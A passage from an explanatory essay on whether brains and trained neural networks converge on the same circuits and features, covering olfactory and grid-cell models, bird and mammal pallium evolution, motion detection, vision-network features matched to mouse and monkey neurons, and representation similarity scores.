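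John (2026), in *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, quotes the neuroscientist Venkatesh Murthy, a senior researcher on the study, as saying "you robustly converge on the way animals do it". This is true of most, but not all, of the simulations. With 60 receptor types, about as many as an adult fly has, neurons that started with several types usually kept a handful, while neurons that started with one type kept one. Both arrangements were stable because the optimised receptors had become so similar that it mattered little which of them a neuron carried. When the researchers shuffled the sensitivities to make the receptors more distinct, nearly all neurons settled on one type.

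Real receptors probably lie between the two, and several intermediate versions also favoured one type per neuron. More noise in the neurons strengthened this preference. The model therefore gives a reason for the rule and some idea of when it might fail. Many neurons of the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carry several receptor types, which are often closely related. John suggests that this may be useful where odours often occur together, but Fernández del Castillo and colleagues found that such co-occurrence had only a weak effect. In their simulations, combining similar receptors in a neuron was harmless but gave no benefit.

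This model also has built-in assumptions. It has as many glomeruli as receptor types, and the researchers held one receptor per neuron fixed while they optimised the sensitivities. However, optimising receptors and neurons together gave similar results, so the order of the steps probably does not explain the outcome. The model stops at the glomeruli, so it provides no evidence for the match in Kenyon cell wiring.

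### How much each match is worth

The early grid-cell networks are weaker evidence than they first seemed. They looked stronger than the smell-circuit networks because a hexagonal lattice is such a specific pattern, but the modeller had to specify outputs with an unrealistic shape, and those outputs fixed the spacing of the lattice. Small changes to the outputs removed the grids and left navigation intact, as one would expect if the modeller had put the structure in. The newer models start from more general requirements and explain more of the facts, including multiple modules. They show that grids are a good solution to a precisely stated problem, which has to specify more than keeping track of position.

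Glomeruli are a less intricate pattern than grid cells, but they still formed when modellers changed the task, the layers and the odour statistics. They also appeared in a model with a different objective. The modellers mainly had to supply excitatory wiring, which the animals have. Glomeruli are much better evidence than grid cells that separate learners reach the same circuit. This evidence covers the first stages of smell, and the evidence for the wiring of Kenyon cells is weaker.

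In both cases, the modellers knew which structure they were looking for. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the grid-cell sweep, told the McGovern Institute that networks have so many parameters that reproducing a known result is not very surprising. A prediction made before anyone has looked would be stronger evidence. In the smell work, the closest thing to such a test is the extrapolation from fly to mouse, which succeeded for one task and failed for the other.

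The robustness of the smell circuit also makes it harder to tell which problem the circuit solves. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that different objectives can share a solution, so a match between a network and the brain doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising. Glomeruli, for example, emerge both from classifying odours and from preserving information about them. *Developmental and evolutionary constraints on olfactory circuit selection* (Hiratani and Latham, 2022) uses a third objective, efficient learning, to predict layer sizes in different species. A fly and a network could therefore have the same early wiring for smell but use it quite differently.

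## Have animals evolved the same neural circuits independently?

Similar circuits in two animals are evidence of convergence only if each lineage evolved its circuit separately. A circuit inherited from a common ancestor arose only once, so its presence in both animals gives little reason to expect other learning systems to arrive at it.

### Inherited or evolved twice?

Family trees provide one kind of evidence about whether a trait evolved independently. If two animals share a trait and nearly all their relatives have it too, it probably arose once, in an ancestor of the whole group. If most of the relatives lack it, separate origins are more likely. Vertebrates and squid both have camera eyes, for example, but most of the animals between them on the tree don't, so these eyes probably evolved separately.

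Biologists also look at development, since organs inherited from a common ancestor usually grow from the same part of the embryo in similar steps. In *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution*, García-Moreno and Molnár (2020) consider the developmental history of cells fundamental to deciding which brain regions correspond across species.

A third kind of evidence is which genes the cells use. Chickens lack the layered neocortex of mammals, but Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, report that some chicken neurons use the counterparts of genes specific to particular neocortical layers. Comparing genes can mislead, because the result may depend on which genes one picks. Two brain regions can also start using the same genes independently, as critics cited in *Neural progenitors,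 patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* suggested for two parts of the bird brain.

A trait can also be both convergent and homologous. Bird and bat wings evolved separately, but both are modified forelimbs with bones inherited from a common ancestor. In deep homology, organs with separate origins depend on the same inherited genes. For example, flies and mice both need versions of the Pax6 gene to grow eyes, although their eyes have very different structures and their common ancestor probably had much simpler ones.

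Deep homology matters here because two circuits that evolved separately from the same starting materials aren't two independent trials. The shared materials limit what can evolve, so it isn't very surprising when the results are similar.

### Birds, reptiles and mammals

The best-studied case is the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals it includes the six-layered neocortex, while in birds it consists mostly of unlayered clumps of neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, Harvey Karten discovered in the 1960s that a region of the bird pallium called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits that resemble those of the neocortex. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos,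 found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

In the finished circuit, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. The integrator neurons drive output neurons, whose long fibres leave the pallium. Mammals, birds and reptiles all have such circuits, and the corresponding neurons share some electrical properties and a few regulatory genes.

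In one of three related studies that appeared in *Science* in February 2025, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, asked whether chicks, geckos and mice build the circuit in the same way. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA. This let them find out later where the neurons born at a given time had settled. The order differed between species, and even between two circuits in the same brain:

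| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Order in which the neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output neurons first, integrators last |
| Chick dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral | Input neurons first |
| Chick hyperpallium (a second sensory region) | Dorsal | No link between a neuron's birth time and its role |
| Gecko dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral | Input neurons first |
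| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output neurons first |

In mammals, the ventral part mostly becomes the amygdala and the piriform cortex, which processes smell. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, while a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places to build the circuit in its ridge.

The researchers then measured which genes were active in several thousand early-born neurons from chicks and mice, and used an algorithm to group similar cells regardless of species. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues found much the same split when they compared chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory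 neuron are shared, while excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal region have diverged. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built from different cell types.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the growth of both circuits as random networks, adding neurons in the order and at the rates they had observed. With suitable connection strengths, the mouse and chick networks developed similar spontaneous activity. The real birth orders also generally gave the highest spectral energy, which increases with the randomness of the connections. These simulations are the weakest part of the study, because random wiring can't show that two circuits process sights or sounds alike. Three stations can also form in only six orders, so the real one could rank highest by chance, and it's unclear why an animal would benefit from high spectral energy.

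### How separate were the origins?

The family tree doesn't show whether the circuit evolved once or several times. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues point out that nobody has described such circuits in amphibians, and that a report of them in fish did not hold up. But this only suggests that the circuit is younger than the split between amphibians and the ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals. A circuit that arose after that split, in the common ancestor of the three groups, would have the same distribution today. If we looked only at which living animals have the circuit, a single origin would be the simplest explanation.

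The case for separate origins therefore depends on developmental evidence, and on the assumption that an inherited circuit keeps its developmental programme. Earlier work with the same labelling method gives this assumption some support, since it found that the cerebellum develops in a tightly conserved sequence across several species. But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concede that their method can't definitively rule out homology. The ancestor could have had the circuit, and its descendants could have kept it while the way it develops changed.

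The gecko's dorsal cortex forms in the same part of the embryo as the mouse neocortex and also produces its output neurons first, so the two circuits could come from a common ancestor. The chick's hyperpallium forms in that part too, but its neurons appear in a different order, even though birds are more closely related to geckos than mice are. Either birds evolved a new dorsal circuit, or the order in which neurons form can change while the circuit persists. The gecko result is preliminary because it comes from two or three embryos at each stage.

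The third *Science* study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Excitatory neurons in birds and mammals were similar to varying degrees, with the closest match between neurons in the bird's mesopallium and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar match in gene activity, and also found that two regions of the bird pallium with different embryonic origins come to use many of the same genes late in development. Gene activity can evidently converge within a single brain, so a match between neurons in different species doesn't prove that they share an evolutionary origin.

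More recent work has strengthened the evidence for inherited parts. In *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, He, Streelman and Qiu (2026) compared about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. Cells of the same type in different species were generally more alike than cells of different types. These types were broad, such as excitatory neurons, so the result shows that vertebrates share components but not that they inherited a particular circuit. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) concluded from studying turtles and geckos that the dorsal ventricular ridge and several other regions were probably present in the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. Fernando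 García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks, also co-authored this study.

Experts still disagree about what the 2025 results mean for the old dispute. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fit Karten's ideas better. García-Moreno said that both were right. The most plausible reading is probably that birds and mammals evolved much of the excitatory circuit by convergence, using inhibitory neurons and genes inherited from their common ancestor.

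### Motion detection in flies and mice

Flies and mice are much more distantly related and have very different eyes, but *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* (Keifer and Summers, 2016) describes a similar sequence of steps in their circuits for detecting motion. In both animals, signals from the light receptors split into an ON pathway for brightening and an OFF pathway for darkening. Cells further along are sensitive to the direction of motion, and the next stage combines their signals into one of four main directions.

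Some of this similarity is unavoidable. A single receptor can't distinguish leftward from rightward motion, because the light changes in the same way as an object passes. Adding the signals from two receptors doesn't help either, since the average of the sum is the same for both directions. A detector has to combine signals from different places and times in a nonlinear way, and the simplest way is to multiply them. The standard model, known as the correlator, does this twice and takes the difference:

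*R*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − *τ*) *B*(*t*) − *A*(*t*) *B*(*t* − *τ*),

where *A* and *B* are the signals from two neighbouring receptors and *τ* is a delay. Suppose *τ* is 20 milliseconds and a spot of light passes *A* and then, 20 milliseconds later, *B*. The delayed signal from *A* coincides with the signal from *B*, so the first product is positive and the second is zero. If the spot moves the other way, the result is negative.

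The correlator explains a lot of data on both insects and primates. But Clark and Fitzgerald (*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, 2024) point out that it approximates the lowest-order nonlinear term in a wide range of possible motion detectors, so two quite different circuits could both look like correlators. The split into ON and OFF pathways and the four directions are more informative, because motion can be detected without them. Even the four directions may have a common external cause, since natural scenes have especially strong horizontal and vertical structure.

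The match could still be inherited from a common ancestor. Keifer and Summers discuss it under the heading of deep homology and regard the basic design as conserved. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, cite the same parallels as a possible case of convergence. Nobody knows whether the common ancestor of flies and mice could detect motion. Barsotti and colleagues suggest also mapping the visual circuits of squid and octopuses. Finding the same steps in this third lineage would strengthen the case for convergence, especially if animals on the branches between the three lineages lacked them.

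### The internal compass

The evidence on heading is less complete. The fly's ring of compass neurons is in a region called the central complex. Rodents have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points in a particular direction. As the animal turns, activity passes from one set of these cells to the next, although the cells aren't laid out in a ring.

The shared ring pattern arises largely because heading is circular. If activity changes smoothly as an animal turns, and each heading has its own pattern of activity, then these patterns must form a closed loop, because a full turn brings the animal back to the first one. Any learner that represents heading this way will have such a loop, whatever its wiring.

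A match in the mechanism that moves the activity would be more informative. The fly and the network that Cueva and colleagues trained both use asymmetric connections to move it. Models of the rodent compass often assume the same mechanism, but there is much less direct evidence for it in mammals. Barsotti and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the circuits for spatial orientation share an overall architecture across species.

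The ancestry of the fly and rodent compasses is also uncertain. Keifer and Summers report a proposal by Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth that the insect central complex is homologous to the vertebrate basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. If so, the fly's compass is in a structure inherited from an ancestor shared with vertebrates. But most of the rodent's compass lies outside the basal ganglia, so this homology wouldn't show that the two compasses have a common origin. For now, the artificial network is better evidence than the animals that a compass can arise without inheritance.

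### Same problem, different circuits

Other comparisons show clear differences. In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, orientation-tuned neurons form pinwheels, while in mice and rats, neurons with different preferences are largely intermingled. Grey squirrels are active by day and see well but also lack pinwheels, so poor eyesight doesn't fully explain the difference. Monkeys share pinwheels with cats but are more closely related to mice, so either pinwheels evolved more than once or the ancestors of rodents lost them. Either way, tuning to edges doesn't require a particular layout of the cells.

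Birds and mammals also differ in how they locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In barn owls, nerve fibres delay the signals from each ear by different amounts, and each neuron responds most when the two signals arrive together. Different neurons therefore respond to different directions, forming a map. In gerbils and guinea pigs, many of the corresponding neurons respond best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. These animals probably compare the total activity on the two sides of the brain instead.

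The different problems that the owl and the gerbil face could explain part of the difference between their circuits. If a gerbil's ears are 3 cm apart, the longest delay is about 0.03/340 seconds, or 90 microseconds. That is less than 5% of the 2,000-microsecond cycle of a 500 Hz tone, so neurons tuned to different delays within this range would respond almost identically. If an owl's ears are 5 cm apart, the longest delay is about 150 microseconds, which is three quarters of a cycle at 5,000 Hz, so a map is much more useful to the owl. But chickens also rely on low frequencies, and they have a map like the owl's. The difference between birds and mammals therefore seems to depend on their history as well as on the problem.

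History also explains why the light receptors in the vertebrate retina face away from the lens, so that light has to cross several layers of cells to reach them (Cisek and Hayden, 2022, *Neuroscience needs evolution*). The receptors of early vertebrate ancestors pointed outwards, but ended up facing inwards when the tissue folded into a tube. This did little harm because the animals were nearly transparent. Flipping the receptors later would have disrupted the rest of the eye's development. Squid and octopuses don't form such a tube, and their receptors face the light. Hawks see extremely well with the vertebrate arrangement, so a design can persist in excellent eyes without being the best possible one.

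### Does repetition point to an optimum?

Many researchers would like to go further and conclude that a circuit that evolved repeatedly is at least close to optimal. They argue that several lineages would be unlikely to evolve the same circuit separately unless it worked better than the alternatives. If the circuit is close to optimal, an artificial learner with the same problem should find it too. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues similarly speculate that circuits in the pallium are more efficient when arranged in three stations.

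Cisek and Hayden object to treating evolution as a search for the best solution, because selection acts on variants of what already exists and development limits which variants can occur. They compare the genome to a recipe in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Most successful changes add a step at the end, duplicate something that can then specialise, or drop a whole sequence of steps. A design can therefore be common because it was easy to reach from a shared starting point.

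Suppose 100 different circuits would do a job equally well and each of two lineages ends up with one at random. The chance that they match is 1 in 100, so a match would be good evidence that one circuit is better than the others. If the lineages' shared ancestry means they can evolve only three of these circuits, the chance is 1 in 3, and a match is much weaker evidence. A fly and a mouse are more distantly related than a chick and a mouse, so a match between them should count for more, provided that it isn't inherited. Trained networks don't have to grow from an embryo, which removes this limit, but their designers impose others.

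The alternatives also have to be realistic. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, argue that shared external pressures or a mathematical constraint often lie behind convergence. If the constraint leaves only one possible design, calling that design optimal adds little. A three-station circuit may be partly the result of such a constraint, because almost any system that processes a signal has an input, a middle and an output. The detailed connections and electrical properties of the neurons are better evidence than the number of stations.

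Researchers can also easily count similarities and overlook differences. Chicks and mice have the same three stations, but their excitatory neurons differ in embryonic origin, birth order and gene activity. Whether the circuits count as "the same" depends on which features are compared. Even mammals differ from one another. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, found that certain upper- and lower-layer neurons in the visual cortex are more distinct in mice than in opossums. Barsotti and colleagues sensibly propose comparing close relatives first, such as squid and octopuses, and using the result as a baseline for judging similarities with insects and mice.

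Finally, whether a circuit is optimal depends on the task and the conditions. Clark and Fitzgerald note that the correlator is the best motion detector when the signal is weak relative to the noise, but that dividing the rate of change in time by the rate of change in space is best when the signal is strong. They also warn that a circuit can perform the optimal calculation even if its cells don't carry it out in the optimal way. No single theory of optimality has accounted for motion detection across species.

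Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, but added "at least within vertebrates". Octopuses can solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids, yet their brains have little in common with vertebrate brains except that both are made of neurons. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggests that studying octopuses could reveal which constraints apply to every intelligent animal. If octopuses shared a specific circuit with birds and mammals that their common ancestor lacked, it would be much better evidence of an optimum than anything yet found in the pallium.

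## Do vision networks and visual cortex contain the same features?

A feature here is the property of an image that a network unit or a neuron responds to, such as an edge at one angle. An image classifier and a mouse share no ancestor, so common descent cannot explain a feature found in both. Researchers have described many individual units and neurons in enough detail to compare them one feature at a time.

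Engineers took the basic plan of convolutional networks, the type used in most of these comparisons, from the visual cortex, so the networks aren't completely independent of brains. In this plan, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones. Resemblances that follow from the plan are weak evidence for universal abstractions. The plan doesn't specify which patterns the units respond to, so a match in those patterns is stronger evidence.

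### Finding out what a unit or neuron responds to

The quickest way to learn what a unit detects is to look at the photographs that activate it most, but this can mislead because photographs contain many things at once. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and found many clocks among its top images. To test whether the unit responded to clocks or curves, they used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activity. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activity, and for this unit the image showed a curve.

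Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. The unit responded most strongly to clear curves at the right angle. Weaker responses were harder to interpret, and images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activity. Many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

Physiologists can't calculate how to change a pixel to make a real neuron fire faster, and recording time limits how many images they can show an animal. For decades they mostly tested neurons with stimuli chosen in advance, such as striped patterns or faces, so they were unlikely to discover responses to features nobody had thought to test. Digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to any image, help get around these limits. Researchers use the twin to optimise images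 that should make a neuron fire faster, then show them to the animal to check whether the real neuron responds as predicted.

This check is important because some twins include layers from image classifiers. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built their twins of monkey neurons on networks already trained to classify photographs. If such a twin resembled a classifier, some of the similarity could come from those pretrained layers.

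### Edges and curves

Physiologists discovered edge detectors long before anyone trained a network that had them. They distinguish simple cells, which respond to an edge at one angle and one exact position, from complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Gabor filters describe the simple cells of cats and monkeys well but fit those of mice less well. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that a mouse neuron's preferred angle can vary across its receptive field.

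The image that activates a monkey's neuron most may show only half of the neuron's tuning. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, and 394 in V4, a later visual area. Many had a raised resting firing rate, which one feature increased and a different feature suppressed. The curve unit in InceptionV1, by contrast, outputs zero for almost 90% of image patches and can't go lower. A neuron and a network unit that respond most to similar images can therefore respond quite differently to other images.

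Researchers also found tuning to curves in brains before they found it in networks. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes how Pasupathy and Connor recorded from 109 V4 neurons while monkeys looked at 366 shapes. Most neurons responded to a variety of shapes, as long as the outline had a certain form at a certain position, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) then tested the units of an image classifier as if they were neurons. Many units had similar selectivity, approaching that of the clearest V4 examples.

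*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Researchers showed AlexNet, an early image classifier, images tailored to monkey neurons. Units that preferred curves responded more to images tailored to V4 neurons than to images tailored to neurons in earlier areas, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

InceptionV1's curve units also respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues mention a monkey V4 neuron that responded strongly to a circular shape with lines protruding from it. One neuron is very little evidence. But if many neurons shared this preference, it would be stronger evidence that the network and the cortex contain the same feature than curve detection alone, because a curve detector doesn't obviously need it.

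### A feature found in networks first

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how finely it varies. Fur and gravel have a high frequency, while a cloud or a blurred wall has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units, out of 256 in an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to high frequency on one side of their receptive field and low frequency on the other. The researchers had not expected to find them. Each unit responds to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover all 360 degrees. For example, the units respond to a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background and to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

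The weights show how the network computes this. Some units in the layer before respond to fine texture in general and others to coarse texture. If *F* and *C* are the fine and coarse signals on the left (L) and right (R), a simplified detector is

activity = max(0, *F*_L − *F*_R + *C*_R − *C*_L).

Suppose feathers give *F* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.1, while sky gives *F* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.8. With feathers on the left and sky on the right, the activity is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. The activity is zero with feathers on both sides, because the terms cancel, and also with the two sides swapped, because the sum is negative.

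Olah and colleagues had warned that correlated units in two networks might still detect different things. For instance, a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would often be active together. They therefore wanted evidence of the same feature, built from the same weights, in many networks. High-low frequency detectors come close to this standard. The 2021 article found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. It also found the same fine and coarse components in the weights of three networks besides InceptionV1.

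In 2020, Olah and colleagues also proposed a test of whether universality extends to brains. They thought it would be extremely strong evidence if biologists found a feature that artificial networks had predicted. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for such a feature.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons that fit this description fairly well. They wanted to know how much an image can change while a neuron's response stays strong, and proceeded as follows:

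1. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs for half a second each while recording thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope that detects activity as fluorescence.
2. Overnight, they trained a digital twin. Its predictions for new photographs had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.
3. For each neuron studied, they calculated the image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that response.
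4. They showed these images to the same neurons.

For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field but differed in the other part, where any piece of a particular texture would excite the neuron. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part, and only 5% preferred the opposite.

The real neurons largely confirmed the predictions. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the predicted 85%. The researchers also tested other images in live mice:

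| Images | Response, as a share of the response to the varied images |
|---|---|
| The best image with random changes, which altered the pixels less than the varied images did | 55% |
| Natural image patches that were closer to the best image than the varied images were | 63% |
| A single texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| A fixed pattern in one part and pieces of a texture in the other | 86% |

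The last two rows are the best evidence for the two-part description. Electrode recordings gave similar results, so the pattern is probably not an artifact of the microscope method.

To study boundaries, the researchers filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes. In the twin's predictions, 99% of the neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary, and for 78% the stripes on the two sides of that boundary differed in frequency. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to uniform stripes, so the method doesn't produce a preference for boundaries in every cell. The researchers ran these tests only on the twin, not on live mice.

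### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write that the mouse cells closely parallel the network's detectors. Both have a receptive field divided by spatial frequency, which is a specific and unusual property. But the low-frequency side of a mouse cell responds to a particular pattern in one place. When the researchers replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55%. In the network, the low-frequency side responds to coarse texture in general. The detectors are also only a small family in the network, whereas the mouse neurons typically have a frequency difference between the two parts of their receptive field.

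It's unclear whether the circuits in vision networks and visual cortex match. Ding and colleagues used a map of the connections in one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them signals. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. This small difference fits the idea that the cortex builds tolerance in steps, but it doesn't show that a two-part cell combines fine-texture inputs on one side with coarse-texture inputs on the other.

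The mouse cells may not have the same role as the network's detectors either. In InceptionV1, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections from the high-low frequency detectors help to detect boundaries. The mouse cells would also be useful for detecting boundaries, but we can't tell from their tuning alone what later brain areas do with their signals.

This case is a better example of prediction than grid cells or the smell circuit, where the modellers knew which structure they were looking for. Researchers had described the feature in networks and named it as a candidate before the mouse study appeared, but they had not said which species or brain area would have it, or how similar it would have to be. Sophia Sanborn, an author of the mouse study, had also discussed links with neuroscience with Olah's team. Knowing about the detectors couldn't have changed how the neurons responded,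 but it could have influenced which aspects of the images the researchers measured.

The 2025 preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* suggested in its abstract that universal visual representations govern biological and artificial systems. The published paper's abstract leaves this out, which seems wise for a result from one species. V1 differs between mice and primates, and nobody has established that monkeys have cells with bipartite invariance.

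The cause is also uncertain. Photographers often focus on the subject and blur the background, which would make frequency boundaries useful to a classifier. Mice don't grow up looking at photographs, so a shared cause would have to be more general, such as that objects tend to differ in texture from their surroundings.

### Cells and units that respond to a person

The match that looks most like a shared concept involves people. Researchers can record single neurons in some epilepsy patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a neuron that fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Some neurons of this kind also respond to a person's written or spoken name. Neuroscientists call them concept cells. In 2026, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of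 human concept neurons during sleep* reported 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the matching written name.

Sixteen years after the discovery of the Aniston neuron, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares it to a human neuron that responds to the actress Halle Berry.

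CLIP's training helps to explain this. A photograph of a spider and a photograph of the word "spider" are both likely to have captions that mention spiders, so the network does better if it treats them alike. People also learn names while looking at things, but they don't learn them from millions of captions.

These human neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, rather than in the visual cortex, and they seem to follow associations as well as identity. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, concept cells may help form new memories, such as meeting someone in a particular place, which requires new associations to form quickly.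 CLIP's weights are fixed after training, so its units can't store new memories this way, and they probably serve a different function from the cells despite their similar tuning.

### One dictionary for three networks

Comparing single units misses features that are spread across several units. Units that respond to more than one feature also complicate the comparison. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder helps with both problems. It is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

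Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each network and then look for matches. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision networks. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and ViT from images with category labels. Each network has its own encoder, which turns its activity into a list of feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns such a list back into activity. One training step works like this:

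1. The algorithm picks a network *i* at random and encodes its activity *A*ᵢ for a batch of images. It keeps only the *K* strongest features: *Z* = TopK(*W*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)), where *W*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights.
2. Each network's decoder *D*ⱼ tries to reconstruct that network's own activity from the same list, as *ZD*ⱼ.
3. The algorithm adds up the three errors and adjusts the encoder and decoder of network *i* to reduce the total.

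A feature that the encoder finds in one network therefore has to help reconstruct the other two. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks and received the top evenness score of 1, on a scale where a feature active in only one network scores 0. Another large group scored about 0.6. A feature equally common in two networks and absent from the third would score log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63, so this group mostly consists of features active mainly in two networks. The prominent shared features included the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, and dog faces without the eyes. Few features were active mainly in one network, but DINOv2 had some for geometry and SigLIP had some for text.

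Features that are equally common in different networks aren't necessarily active on the same images. When one network showed one of the roughly 100 most important features, all three showed it 50–80% of the time. The average across all features was much lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

The method also favours shared features, because a shared feature reduces all three errors at once. When the researchers trained a separate dictionary for each network, only 23% to 38% of the features in the joint dictionary had a close counterpart in the separate one. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training uncovers shared features that separate training misses. The low overlap could also mean that the features depend partly on how the dictionary is trained. Training two separate dictionaries on the same network would show how much dictionaries differ even without joint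 training.

The researchers also found that the most widely shared features were the most important for reconstruction. This is less surprising given that their measure of importance increases with a feature's average activity, so a feature that is often active will tend to score highly for both sharing and importance.

The study is better evidence for universality among networks than for a match with brains, because it includes no biological neurons. The three networks are also all vision transformers trained on images that people had collected.

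### Which features get compared?

People notice features they have words for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this worry and offers its 15 units as evidence that researchers can also understand unintuitive features. But these units are easy to describe once someone has worked them out. The unit for cats and cars has no such simple description, and it's hard to imagine how a physiologist would recognise its counterpart in a brain.

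A list of matches also doesn't show how many features failed to match. Suppose a network and a mouse's visual cortex each have 50 kinds of feature and share ten of them. Researchers who looked for resemblances might eventually report all ten. Their papers would look much the same if all 50 kinds matched and they had studied only ten so far.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to pick neurons and units at random, test both with the same images, and count the failures as well as the successes. The mouse study makes this feasible because Ding and colleagues have already generated strongly activating images for over 10,000 neurons. Researchers could show these images to several networks and count how many of the neurons have a close counterpart.

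## Do networks become more alike as they grow?

Comparing whole representations avoids choosing which features to match. Researchers give two networks the same items and calculate a single score for how similar their representations are. If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, this score should rise as networks become more capable. It often does, but part of the rise comes from how the scores are calculated, and the rest depends on which items researchers use.

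### Two similarity scores

Suppose two networks respond to the same *n* items. The table *X* has a row for each item and a column for each unit of the first network, and *Y* does the same for the second. After subtracting each unit's average activity, one can calculate the two kernels, *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the kernels match:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

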